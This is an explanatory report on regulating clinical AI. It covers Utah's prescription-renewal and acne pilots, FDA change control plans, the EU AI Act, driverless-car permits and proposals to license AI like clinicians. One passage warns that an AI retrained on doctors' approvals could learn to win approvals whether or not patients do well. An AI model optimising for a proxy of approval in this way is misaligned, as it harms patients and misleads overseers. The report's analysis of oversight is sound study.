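Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small but doesn't give the number of cases, which greatly affects how precise the agreement rate is. If the AI recommended renewal in 180 cases, an agreement rate of 91% would be compatible with a true rate from about 86% to 94%. With 1,800 cases, the range would be about 90% to 92%.

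The state has started an independent evaluation to check the reported data. In late November 2026, its published answers about the pilots included no results from that evaluation and no newer figures for Doctronic. The agreement's 12 months ended in October. In the same answers, the state said that the office decides on any continuation, but did not report that it had granted one.

Earlier, after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. It also reported that Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and the doctors as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. These findings are encouraging, but a doctor had approved every renewal, so they show that the AI and the doctors together had caused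 no known serious harm and little about what the AI would do alone. The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

### Retuning the AI during the pilot

The agreement allows the AI to change during the pilot. It provides for regular updates to the safety settings and for "feedback loops that incorporate clinical outcomes into AI training protocols". The AI can therefore learn from the results of its own decisions about patients. The agreement doesn't specify how the training works, so this may or may not be reinforcement learning.

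Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the referrals that doctors found overly cautious. The state's presentation to the medical board, however, describes the same caution as good.

Retuning could let about 87 of every 1,000 patients get their renewal without waiting for a doctor. But a less cautious AI may also approve some requests that it was right to refer. If the change let through all 87 of the unnecessary referrals and one in ten of the 193 appropriate ones, about 19 more patients in every 1,000 would get a renewal that a doctor would have wanted to examine first. That would nearly double the 22 renewals that neither reviewer approved.

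Doctronic may also have a financial reason to prefer a less cautious AI, if the company earns its $4 only when the AI renews a prescription. The office says it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by referring fewer patients. Yet one measure in Doctronic's agreement is the share of requests the AI approves.

The information the AI learns from may also be skewed. Doctronic must report any harm it becomes aware of, but a patient who bleeds after a renewal may go to a hospital that never contacts the company. By contrast, the doctors' approvals reach Doctronic in every case during the first two phases. An AI that learns mainly from these approvals could become very good at producing renewals that doctors accept, whether or not the patients do well.

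The agreement doesn't restart the count after such a change. If Doctronic retuned its AI after 200 prescriptions in a drug group, the new version would need only 50 more to reach 250. Even if it handled all 50 correctly, its true error rate could be as high as 6%. The office has to approve the move and can end the agreement at any time, so it could refuse to let the group advance or ask for more cases. But it would first have to know that the AI had changed, and the agreement's list of required contents for the monthly reports doesn't explicitly include model changes.

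### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026, Utah added three pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercises for women. Neither had begun by 8 October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The third, by Nolla Health, goes further than the renewal pilots because its AI assesses adults with acne and starts their treatment. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that prices start at $4.99 a month.

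The AI uses photographs of the patient's face and their answers to set questions, and can choose only from creams and gels that were approved in advance. It must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. These refusals are called hard stops.

Headlines such as Vohnoutka's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) could give the impression that no doctor is involved. Patients don't visit a doctor, but doctors do review the prescriptions, at first before the patient gets them and later only afterwards. The two fullest accounts differ on the details:

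| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
| 2 | Physicians review prescriptions daily after the AI issues them, for 500 patients | Physicians review prescriptions weekly after the AI issues them |
| 3 | Physicians review a sample every week | Physicians review at least 10% every month |

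In both accounts, the first stage is the only one in which a doctor sees every prescription before it is issued, and by the third stage many patients will receive one that no doctor reads. The state's account is more authoritative on what the state requires, but it describes this kind of pilot in general, which may explain some of the differences between the two.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the AI can leave the first stage only if it agrees with physicians at least 95% of the time and misses no hard stops "across hundreds of cases". If the first stage has only 100 patients, it is unclear where hundreds of cases would come from. Few of those patients are likely to trigger a hard stop. If five are pregnant and the AI correctly refuses all five, it could still miss up to 45% of pregnant patients in future. Nolla could test the hard stops more thoroughly with invented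 patients before relying on the live results.

Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases, which would pass this gate but fail Legion's. The state requires less agreement on a first prescription than on a renewal, even though it considers starting a treatment the more serious responsibility. The lower mark is defensible because a poorly chosen acne cream usually does much less harm than a mistake with an antidepressant, and doctors can reasonably disagree about which cream to try first.

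The acne pilot also has a stopping rule that Doctronic's original agreement lacks. Nolla must report a severe adverse event or critical system failure to the state within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to approving every prescription in advance. Doctronic's agreement requires it to report any harm it learns of, but the AI keeps its current level of independence unless the office steps in.

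## What rules apply to systems that keep changing after approval?

Utah lets Doctronic adjust its AI during the pilot without restarting the count of reviewed prescriptions. Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and driverless cars have longer experience with systems that change after approval. Some require the approved system to stay fixed, some approve future changes in advance, and some expand what the system may do in stages.

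### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, a developer normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a significant change to a medical device. In 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the developer can then make the changes it describes without a new application.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

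1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the new version should reach.
2. The modification protocol explains how the developer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, and sets the results a new version must achieve.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

A plan can cover retraining to improve accuracy, new sources of data, and better performance in a particular group of patients. The FDA illustrates the limits with invented devices:

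| Device | A plan could cover | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Reducing false alarms | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Analysis of skin lesions for primary care | Running on more smartphones | Using a heat-sensing camera, or giving results directly to patients |
| Advice on ventilator settings | Retraining for one group of patients at particular hospitals | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

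Changes made under a plan must keep the device within its intended use, so a plan can let a model improve but is a poor way to give it more independence. An insulin system approved to advise doctors would almost certainly need a new application before it could dose patients on its own.

The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025. It isn't binding, but the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) warns that departing from an approved plan can make a device illegal to sell.

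### What a new version has to achieve

In the intensive-care example, the developer wants fewer false alarms without missing many more unstable patients. The FDA uses letters instead of numbers for the limits, but suppose the original device catches 90% of unstable patients and the non-inferiority margin is 2 percentage points. The developer can release a retrained version if it stays within that margin and clearly reduces false alarms. Otherwise, the old version stays in use.

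The next version must also come within 2 points of the original 90%. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest one, so that small permitted losses can't add up.

A real plan covers Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only CT scans. Version 2 adds the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on version 1 when any of these is missing. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 had to detect more than 30% of patients with the disease, correctly rule it out in more than 80% of the others, and be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure.

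| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Plausible range for the true change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected, of 83 patients with the disease | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) | −1.2 to +9.1 points |
| Correctly cleared, of 217 others | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) | −0.5 to +3.7 points |

Version 2 passed easily, although the improvement could be due to chance. The margin was generous, since a 10-point loss would mean missing about eight more of the 83 patients. Among patients whose lungs still worked fairly well, both versions detected only 11.8% of cases. The maker, IMVARIA, took part in the study.

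Testing versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, but a developer who tries 20 versions this way will tend to pick one that happens to suit those patients. The FDA therefore wants developers to keep test data away from the people training the model, and to explain how they will prevent this problem if they use the data repeatedly.

Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). For about 28% of those plans, the researchers could not find all the elements they looked for, such as how the developer would tell users about a change.

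### Does any approved device learn while in use?

An FDA official said in November 2024 that the agency had not authorised any adaptive AI device, according to MedTech Dive, and devices on the market are still generally locked.

The FDA's guidance allows continuous learning. A plan can include updates that software makes automatically, and these can differ between hospitals or even patients. The FDA suggests that developers set boundaries on such updates. For example, an insulin system might update itself every week as long as no recommended dose differs by more than two units from the approved version's.

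Testing each update is the harder problem. A developer can run a new diagnostic model on stored cases within hours, but stored cases are a poor test of new treatment advice. So in the FDA's ventilator example, the developer has to check the retrained model against patient outcomes and adverse events, which takes much longer. Change control plans therefore suit diagnostic systems better than systems that learn to treat patients by reinforcement learning.

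### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, reject its output and stop it. The Act also requires developers to help supervisors remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still followed mistakes planted in ChatGPT's output. The Act doesn't specify what share of errors a supervisor should catch or how many cases one person may supervise.

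The Act requires developers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions. If the system keeps learning after it goes on sale, the European Commission's *Article 15* also requires them to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs.

Suppose a sepsis AI catches 80 of 100 younger patients with sepsis but only 50 of 100 older ones, and doctors order the confirming blood test only when the AI raises an alarm. The hospital's records will show 80 cases among the younger patients and 50 among the older ones. An AI retrained on those records will estimate that sepsis is less common in older patients and raise even fewer alarms for them. Testing a random sample of patients regardless of the AI's output would break this feedback loop.

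Under the EU AI Act, a developer who makes a "substantial modification" to a system must put it through a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. The Act exempts changes that the developer defined in advance and included in the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this advance description must be.

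Medical AI must also comply with the EU's separate law on medical devices, which has no equivalent exemption. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that the cost of repeated assessments often leads manufacturers to sell a model that doesn't change. A proposed reform would add change control plans to the medical device law. The plans would still cover only changes the developer can foresee, but a system that learns by trial and error may discover a policy nobody foresaw.

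The EU has postponed many of these obligations. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates for the high-risk system requirements: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

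The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also makes it easier to test such AI on real people before approval. The Act originally allowed testing in real-world conditions, outside a regulator's special programme, only for the stand-alone group. The regulation extends this to AI in regulated products but doesn't replace other laws on testing those products, so a medical developer still has to follow the rules for clinical studies.

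The Act's original conditions for such tests include informed consent, qualified supervisors and a limit of six months, which can be extended once. People must also be able to reverse or disregard the AI's decisions. This would make it hard to test a system that injects insulin by itself.

### The UK's AI Airlock

Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, is working with developers to find out where its rules fail for AI. Companies test products under its supervision in a regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock. The Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026) reports that the pilot accepted four of 36 applicants and the second phase accepted seven of 51.

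The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and included software that writes clinical notes, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). Digital Health's *MHRA secures £3.6m to expand AI regulatory sandbox* reports that the phase also examined change control plans and devices whose intended use expands over time. The pilot had already shown that products need monitoring after launch for changes in performance and for users who rely on them too much.

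The Airlock lets a regulator find out which evidence developers can produce before making that evidence compulsory. Seven products are too few to establish how often an AI's updates go wrong.

### Aircraft and their pilots

European aviation is stricter about learning in use. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The guidance covers only models that finish learning before approval. Recordings from ordinary flights can help train a later version, but that version is a change to the aircraft's design and needs approval before it flies.

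EASA's guidance also requires developers to define the conditions in which the AI will operate and to show that the training data cover them. An AI that recognises runways, for instance, would need examples of runways in rain, glare and darkness. If it kept learning in flight, it would no longer be the model that EASA had examined.

Aviation rules allow pilots to learn in flight. A student for a European private licence needs at least 45 hours of training, including 25 with an instructor and ten flying solo under supervision. New co-pilots at US airlines generally need 1,500 hours, while those in Europe can start with roughly 200. Fatal airline accidents are rare in both places, so the number of hours probably matters less than this difference suggests.

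European airline pilots take a test every six months, however many hours they have flown. The test is usually in a simulator, where an examiner can make an engine fail on take-off. Most pilots will never experience this on a real flight, so even 10,000 uneventful hours would not show that they could handle it. A hospital could similarly test an AI on invented cases of rare emergencies.

The six-month interval would suit an AI less well than a pilot, because a pilot's skills usually change little in two months, while a software update can immediately remove an AI's ability. An AI should therefore repeat the test after every update, which takes little work if the cases are stored.

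### California's permits for driverless cars

California regulates driverless cars mainly by widening what they may do. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three kinds of permit:

1. The company may test its cars with a trained safety driver who can take over.
2. It may test them with nobody at the wheel, but with a remote link to the car and a plan for dealing with the police.
3. It may offer the cars to the public.

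A robotaxi company also needs permission from a second agency to carry paying passengers. Companies must certify that their cars are safe, but the permits have not depended on a maximum crash rate. A company must apply again to expand the conditions in which its cars drive, but ordinary software updates don't require it to return to the first stage.

The DMV proposed in 2025 that companies complete 50,000 test miles at one stage before applying for the next. That requirement alone would be a weak test of safety. At the human crash rate that RAND used, a car as safe as a human driver would have about a 91% chance of no reported crash over that distance, and a car ten times as dangerous would still have about a 39% chance. Like the minimum of 20 central lines for a resident, the mileage requirement ensures some experience but little else.

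The state can also take away a permit. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's two driverless permits but let the company continue testing with safety drivers. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise at first showed officials only the part of the video before the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this. The company stopped its driverless service nationwide and later changed the software in 950 cars. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

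No crash statistic would have revealed this fault in advance. The software misidentified what the car had hit and applied a rule that is sensible after most collisions. Every car with the same software could have made the same error, so a single event can justify withdrawing permission from a whole fleet. The regulator also relied heavily on the company for information, as Utah's office does with Doctronic, which collects and reports most of its own results.

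Regulators can restrict part of a system's permission without withdrawing all of it. When California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, it let them continue on other streets. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

Waymo went through these stages and ended up with cars that are safer than human drivers, but this doesn't show that the stages made them safer, because Cruise went through the same ones.

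### Graduated licences for young drivers

The evidence on staged permission is better for people. Most US states give teenagers a graduated licence. In California, someone under 18 must hold a learner's permit for at least six months and complete 50 hours of supervised practice, including ten at night. For the first year after passing the driving test, they generally need an older licensed driver in the car to drive between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. or to carry passengers under 20.

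A 2011 Cochrane review by Russell and colleagues covered 34 studies of such programmes and found that crashes among 16-year-olds typically fell by about 15% in the first year. This figure is per head of population, so some of the fall came from teenagers driving less.

Masten, Foss and Marshall found in the same year that fatal crashes involving 16-year-old drivers were 26% less common under the stricter US programmes than under no programme. But those involving 18-year-old drivers were 12% more common, and there was no clear difference for ages 16 to 19 as a whole. One possible explanation for the higher rate at 18 is that some teenagers wait until then, when the restrictions no longer apply, and start driving alone with less practice.

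An AI could postpone its mistakes in the same way. Suppose a dosing system treats only stable patients for a year and then starts treating unstable ones. It will make few serious errors that year, but it will have learned little about unstable patients, and its supervisors will have seen little of how it treats them. The restriction protects patients during the first year, but for the next stage to be safe too, the system needs supervised practice with unstable patients before that stage begins.

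Unlike a young driver, who usually improves within a year, a locked model also stays exactly as good as it was at the start. Its supervisors learn from the stages how far to trust it, and the developer can learn what to fix.

### Noticing drift and going back to an earlier version

Even a locked model can get worse as its patients or equipment change, which is called drift. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine, whose images differ from those the model learned from.

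Afdideh and colleagues built software that checks 34 measurements, such as temperature, for drift. For each one, it tests whether the values in a new batch of patients differ from those in earlier patients by more than chance would explain. The drift score is the share of measurements that have changed. When the researchers added data from a second hospital, 14 of the 34 had changed, giving a score of 0.41, which was above their warning level of 0.3.

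The software is more reliable with larger batches. With batches of 500 patients, it recognised every batch from the other hospital and raised no false alarms in 100 batches from the original one. A small clinic, however, might need months to see 500 patients.

This method can detect a change before anyone learns which patients had sepsis, but it detects only changes in the patients' measurements. If a new strain of bacteria made the same temperature and blood pressure more dangerous, the measurements would look the same as before while the AI's errors increased. A hospital therefore also needs a CUSUM chart of errors, which could catch this, though only after some patients had been misdiagnosed.

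Official reports of harm are a poor way to track the safety of AI devices. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports about such devices in the FDA's database, which concluded that the reporting system was insufficient for judging their safety. A gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as a reportable event, so a model could miss slightly more cancers each month without anyone having to report it.

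Staff who notice a problem can return the system to an earlier version, which is called rollback. The FDA suggests in its guidance that developers consider criteria for rollback, but it doesn't supply any. Afdideh and colleagues note that neither US nor EU rules specify which measurements should trigger it.

Rolling back to an earlier version works well when an update caused the problem, but less well when the patients have changed, because the earlier version was trained on even older data. In one of Afdideh and colleagues' tests, corrupted data made a retrained model catch only 42.8% of sepsis cases, and the version already in use also failed on the new data, so neither was fit to use. A hospital in that position has to return to care without the AI, so its doctors need to have kept their skills.

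If a system learns every week and a harmful change takes six weeks to show, the system will have updated itself several more times by then. Staff must work out which version was the last good one, and they can do this only if the developer has kept every version and recorded which one was used to treat each patient.

### Fixing the model or fixing its permission

The three approaches hold different things constant:

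| Approach | The model | What it may do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Fixed | Fixed | EASA's guidance on machine learning |
| Approving changes in advance | Changes within a plan | Fixed | Fibresolve |
| Widening permission by stages | Often changes as well | Expands or shrinks with the record | California's driverless cars |

A frozen system is the easiest to supervise, but it isn't always the safest. Suppose a hospital's AI sees 10,000 patients a year. If the developer freezes it, its error rate rises steadily from 2% to 4% as patients change, and it makes about 300 errors that year. With monthly updates, the rate would stay at 2%, for a total of 200 errors. But suppose one update is faulty and errs in 10% of cases until someone notices. That version adds eight errors for every 100 patients. Updating is still better if the hospital rolls the faulty version back within about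 1,250 patients, or six and a half weeks. If that takes three months, freezing would have been safer.

*Cardiovascular Sciences Research Consortium Think Tank* proposes a compromise in which a device learns in a low-risk setting and developers then freeze it until the next planned version. This would suit an AI that interprets heart recordings for research before it guides treatment. It would help less with insulin dosing, because low-risk patients may respond differently from those who most need careful doses.

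Staged permission is the only one of the three that lets an AI earn more independence, and it is also the one in which an update can most easily make the AI's record out of date, as could happen in Utah's pilot. A regulator could avoid this by requiring the model to stay fixed while its supervision is relaxed, and by restoring closer supervision after a significant update until the new version has built up its own record.

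## Should an AI be licensed as a clinician is?

A regulator that lets an AI do more as its record grows, and restricts it again after a bad update, is treating it somewhat like a licensed doctor. Several groups now propose licensing AI outright. Device approval mainly determines whether a company may sell a product for a stated purpose. Doctors must pass exams, practise under supervision, obtain hospital privileges and be reassessed repeatedly, and they can lose their licence for bad work. The proposals would put AI through similar steps, but they disagree about who should issue the licence, how quickly, and who should pay when a licensed AI harms a patient.

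### Exams and a residency for AI

The best-known academic proposal is *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, published by Bressman, Shachar and colleagues in JAMA Internal Medicine in November 2025. They argue that device rules suit a narrow tool from a single manufacturer, such as software that picks out high-risk lung lesions. With a generative AI product, one company may build the model, a second adapt it and a third extend it, so nobody is clearly accountable for the result.

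Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* summarises the steps they propose:

1. The AI passes a "national board examination" for each thing it is meant to do.
2. It works under supervision in accredited health systems, as a kind of residency.
3. Its licence lists the functions it may perform, for which patients, and with how much autonomy.
4. Each hospital decides which of those functions to allow locally, and can switch the AI off if its results fall below set thresholds.
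5. Every year the AI retakes an updated exam, and a board reviews its clinical results.
6. The board investigates complaints. It can put the AI on probation, demand changes, or suspend or revoke the licence, and it publishes what it did.

Ideally, a new federal board would license these systems, so developers wouldn't have to apply to 50 states. The FDA could keep its role in testing products before sale, and state medical boards could handle discipline.

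The third and fourth steps fit AI well, perhaps better than they fit doctors. Hospitals have to narrow a doctor's licence after it is granted, but an AI's licence could be narrow from the start, like ten Cate's entrustment decisions, which each cover a single task.

The residency is a weaker parallel. A locked model doesn't improve with practice, so a residency would only be a long test. An AI that learns by trial and error would improve, but the version up for licensing would have hardly any record. If it updated every week for a year, the final version would have treated only one week's patients. The centre would have to freeze that version and supervise it for longer before licensing it.

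According to Craven (2026) in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, Patel and Blumenthal made a similar proposal in 2026. Patel is a regulatory director at Google, which develops medical AI.

### The Cicero Institute's model bill

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a bill for state legislatures to adopt. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed. The Iowa version, *House Study Bill 766*, would have put AI providers under a new "board of autonomous medical practice".

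The August version, Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would license the company that operates the AI, as a new type of healthcare provider. Each licence has a class and an autonomy level:

| Part of the licence | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Class A | Clinical services that rely on the state's power over medical practice instead of FDA clearance |
| Class B | Services whose software the FDA has cleared or approved for that use |
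| Class C | Therapy, coaching or monitoring, without diagnosis |
| Level L0 | Exempt tools whose makers choose to get a licence anyway, for example to be paid separately |
| Level L1 | Advice about critical or urgent conditions |
| Level L2 | Acting under a human clinician who can intervene |
| Level L3 | Acting alone |

An AI at L2 or L3 could prescribe any drug within its approved scope except controlled substances. A company could move its AI from L2 to L3 by showing that it performed at least as well as humans.

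Every new company would start with a provisional licence, normally for two years. During that time the state could restrict the AI to certain counties, cap its patient numbers, or require doctors to review a set number of its decisions. The company would get a full licence once the AI met human benchmarks. A newer version of the bill, from September, sets the standard at "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider", according to Nonalgorithmic.

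The state would have 30 days to check that an application was complete and then 90 days to decide. If the state missed the deadline, a company that swore it met the insurance, safety and reporting requirements would automatically get a provisional licence. This licence would last for 90 days or until the state decided.

The Cicero Institute argues that patients already suffer from long waits and a shortage of doctors, so a slow regulator does harm too. That supports setting a deadline, but it is a weak reason to let an AI treat patients because an office was understaffed. An AI that saw 500 patients a day could treat 45,000 of them in those 90 days before anyone in government had judged its evidence. The bill could press officials more safely, for instance by granting only an L2 licence when they miss the deadline, with a doctor approving each decision.

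Two other provisions weaken the safeguards. A general rule that materially restricted what licensed AIs may do would need six votes on a nine-member advisory board and written findings of "substantial evidence of a patient-safety risk". Only four members must be practising clinicians, and any four members could block a restriction. There may be no substantial evidence that a new AI is a risk until the AI has hurt people.

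The caps on location and patient numbers also wouldn't apply to consenting patients if a doctor attested that they had a severe condition or several chronic ones, were terminally ill, or couldn't see a suitable clinician in time. These patients may have the most to gain from a new service, but a mistake is also likely to hurt them most. So many people have several chronic conditions that, with this exemption, the caps might hardly limit anything.

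The legal basis for Class A is uncertain. The bill compares these services to tests that a laboratory develops for its own use. In 2025, a federal court in Texas ruled that such tests are professional services, not devices. Courts might not extend that reasoning to an AI that a company offers statewide, and if they don't, the state can't waive federal law.

ALEC, a group of mostly conservative state legislators, has posted the same bill as a draft titled the *Clinical AI Services Act*. The draft would become ALEC's official policy only after the group's members and board approved it.

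### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the day after the date on the Cicero Institute's bill, the FDA published a paper that also borrows from the way doctors qualify, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA invited comments until 19 October. The paper isn't guidance, even in draft, and proposes no change in policy. It also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it discusses.

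The paper first suggests judging an AI's risk on two axes: how independently it acts, and how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the FDA's examples:

| What the AI does | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tells someone what to do | Use hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Go to hospital, or not, with chest pain; change an insulin dose |
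| Acts on its own | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Risk depends on what the AI does in practice. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that advice may still be an instruction even if the AI adds "talk to your doctor". A chat that begins with general information can also turn into instructions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether tools for patients are riskier than tools for professionals, because patients are less able to tell when an answer is wrong.

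Testing before sale would have two steps. The first, benchmarking, resembles an exam and covers ten areas, such as recognising emergencies, refusing requests outside the AI's scope, admitting uncertainty, adjusting doses for weight and kidney function, and giving consistent answers when someone rephrases the question. The developer would have to test the finished product, not just the general-purpose model underneath it. The graders, whether human or AI, should be independent of the developer.

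The second step, clinical confirmation, checks the AI in realistic conditions. The FDA lists five approaches, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. running the AI on stored information from real patients;
2. a silent trial, which the FDA calls shadow deployment;
3. conversations with actors trained to play patients;
4. having clinicians judge the AI's work on real cases;
5. a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

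Not every product would need the fifth. The paper suggests comparing the AI with a clinician panel's consensus or with "a median clinician in practice", as Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports.

After approval, the developer might repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watch for drift. The FDA asks whether good monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before approval. It already does something similar in its TEMPO pilot programme, which exempts some digital health products from premarket authorisation while their makers collect data from real use, according to MedTech Dive.

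Innolitics strongly favours the trade, pointing out that a premarket study tests one version of a product on one group of patients, while monitoring continues for as long as the product is on sale. Innolitics is paid to help companies through FDA review and wants that review to be lighter, but its point is sound. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA has offered similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

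Monitoring can't replace much premarket evidence about serious errors, because it finds them only after they happen. Suppose an AI treats 2,000 patients a day and makes a dangerous error in one case in 500. Clinicians review a random 1% of cases, or 20 a day, and recognise every error they see. On average they will find the first one after 25 days, by which time the errors will have affected about 100 patients. Replacing some premarket evidence with monitoring makes most sense where an error does little harm and somebody can correct it.

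The paper doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the risk grid would require. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. Such a policy would also have hardly any products to cover at present. Innolitics counts one authorised generative AI device, a system from UpDoc cleared in December 2025, but describes it as a conversational front end to a fixed protocol. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that no generative AI devices had been authorised.

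### Doctors, lawyers and medical boards respond

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, opposes giving AI a doctor's licence. The full title of its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* ends with "Not AI". AMA delegates have also adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool, and the AMA rules out using it as an "autonomous decision-maker".

In October 2026 the AMA published a framework for AI agents, which carry out several steps by themselves. Such systems must show evidence that they merit clinical authority, according to *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026). This is compatible with the earlier policy, though it sounds more permissive, if an AI can earn the right to do particular tasks while a doctor remains in charge. In response to the FDA, the AMA called for risk-based oversight.

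Doctors have a financial interest in keeping competitors out, and the Cicero bill states that regulation must not protect the incomes of existing professions. AI companies have at least as strong an interest in entering the market, but neither interest determines how safe an AI is.

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical products and the states regulate the practice of medicine, so an AI that diagnoses and prescribes could fall under both. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, and expect confusion between regulators. Lenz thinks the FDA's ideas for testing before sale fit its existing processes, but that its ideas for monitoring afterwards may need new powers. If so, the FDA might be able to accept more uncertainty at approval but not to require the monitoring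 meant to make up for it.

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the bodies that license and discipline doctors. In its guidance (FSMB, 2024), the federation dealt mainly with doctors who use AI and emphasised that a human remains accountable. But it also advised boards to review their legal definition of practising medicine so that they could oversee "those who provide healthcare, human or otherwise", according to JD Supra.

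In May 2026, a month after Utah's medical board failed to get the Doctronic pilot suspended, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) set up a group to draft recommendations on AI. In its charge to the group, FSMB singled out the risk that autonomous AI may be doing things that count as practising medicine, with little or no direct supervision by a doctor (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). By June, Delaware, Kansas and Texas had joined Utah in passing laws for supervised healthcare AI trials, and seven more states were considering them, according to BOC's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026).

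The federation called in December for tighter oversight and doctor-level standards for AI that delivers care (Landi, 2026, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*). Its recommendations take effect only where state boards adopt them.

### Exam scores and real users

An early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the US medical licensing exam in 2023. A person with that score has also spent years talking to patients at medical school, so the exam can mostly test knowledge. An AI with the same score may be much worse than that person at finding out what is wrong with someone who doesn't know which symptoms matter.

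Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in Nature Medicine in 2026. They gave 1,298 UK adults everyday medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. Participants had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, as a control group, whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

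| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. Some left out important symptoms, and others didn't use a correct suggestion. The models' advice also varied with small changes in wording. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar terms, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

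The researchers then checked whether cheaper tests would have revealed the problem. Exam-style questions did not reveal it. When a second language model played the patient, the results were better than with real people and predicted poorly where real people would fail.

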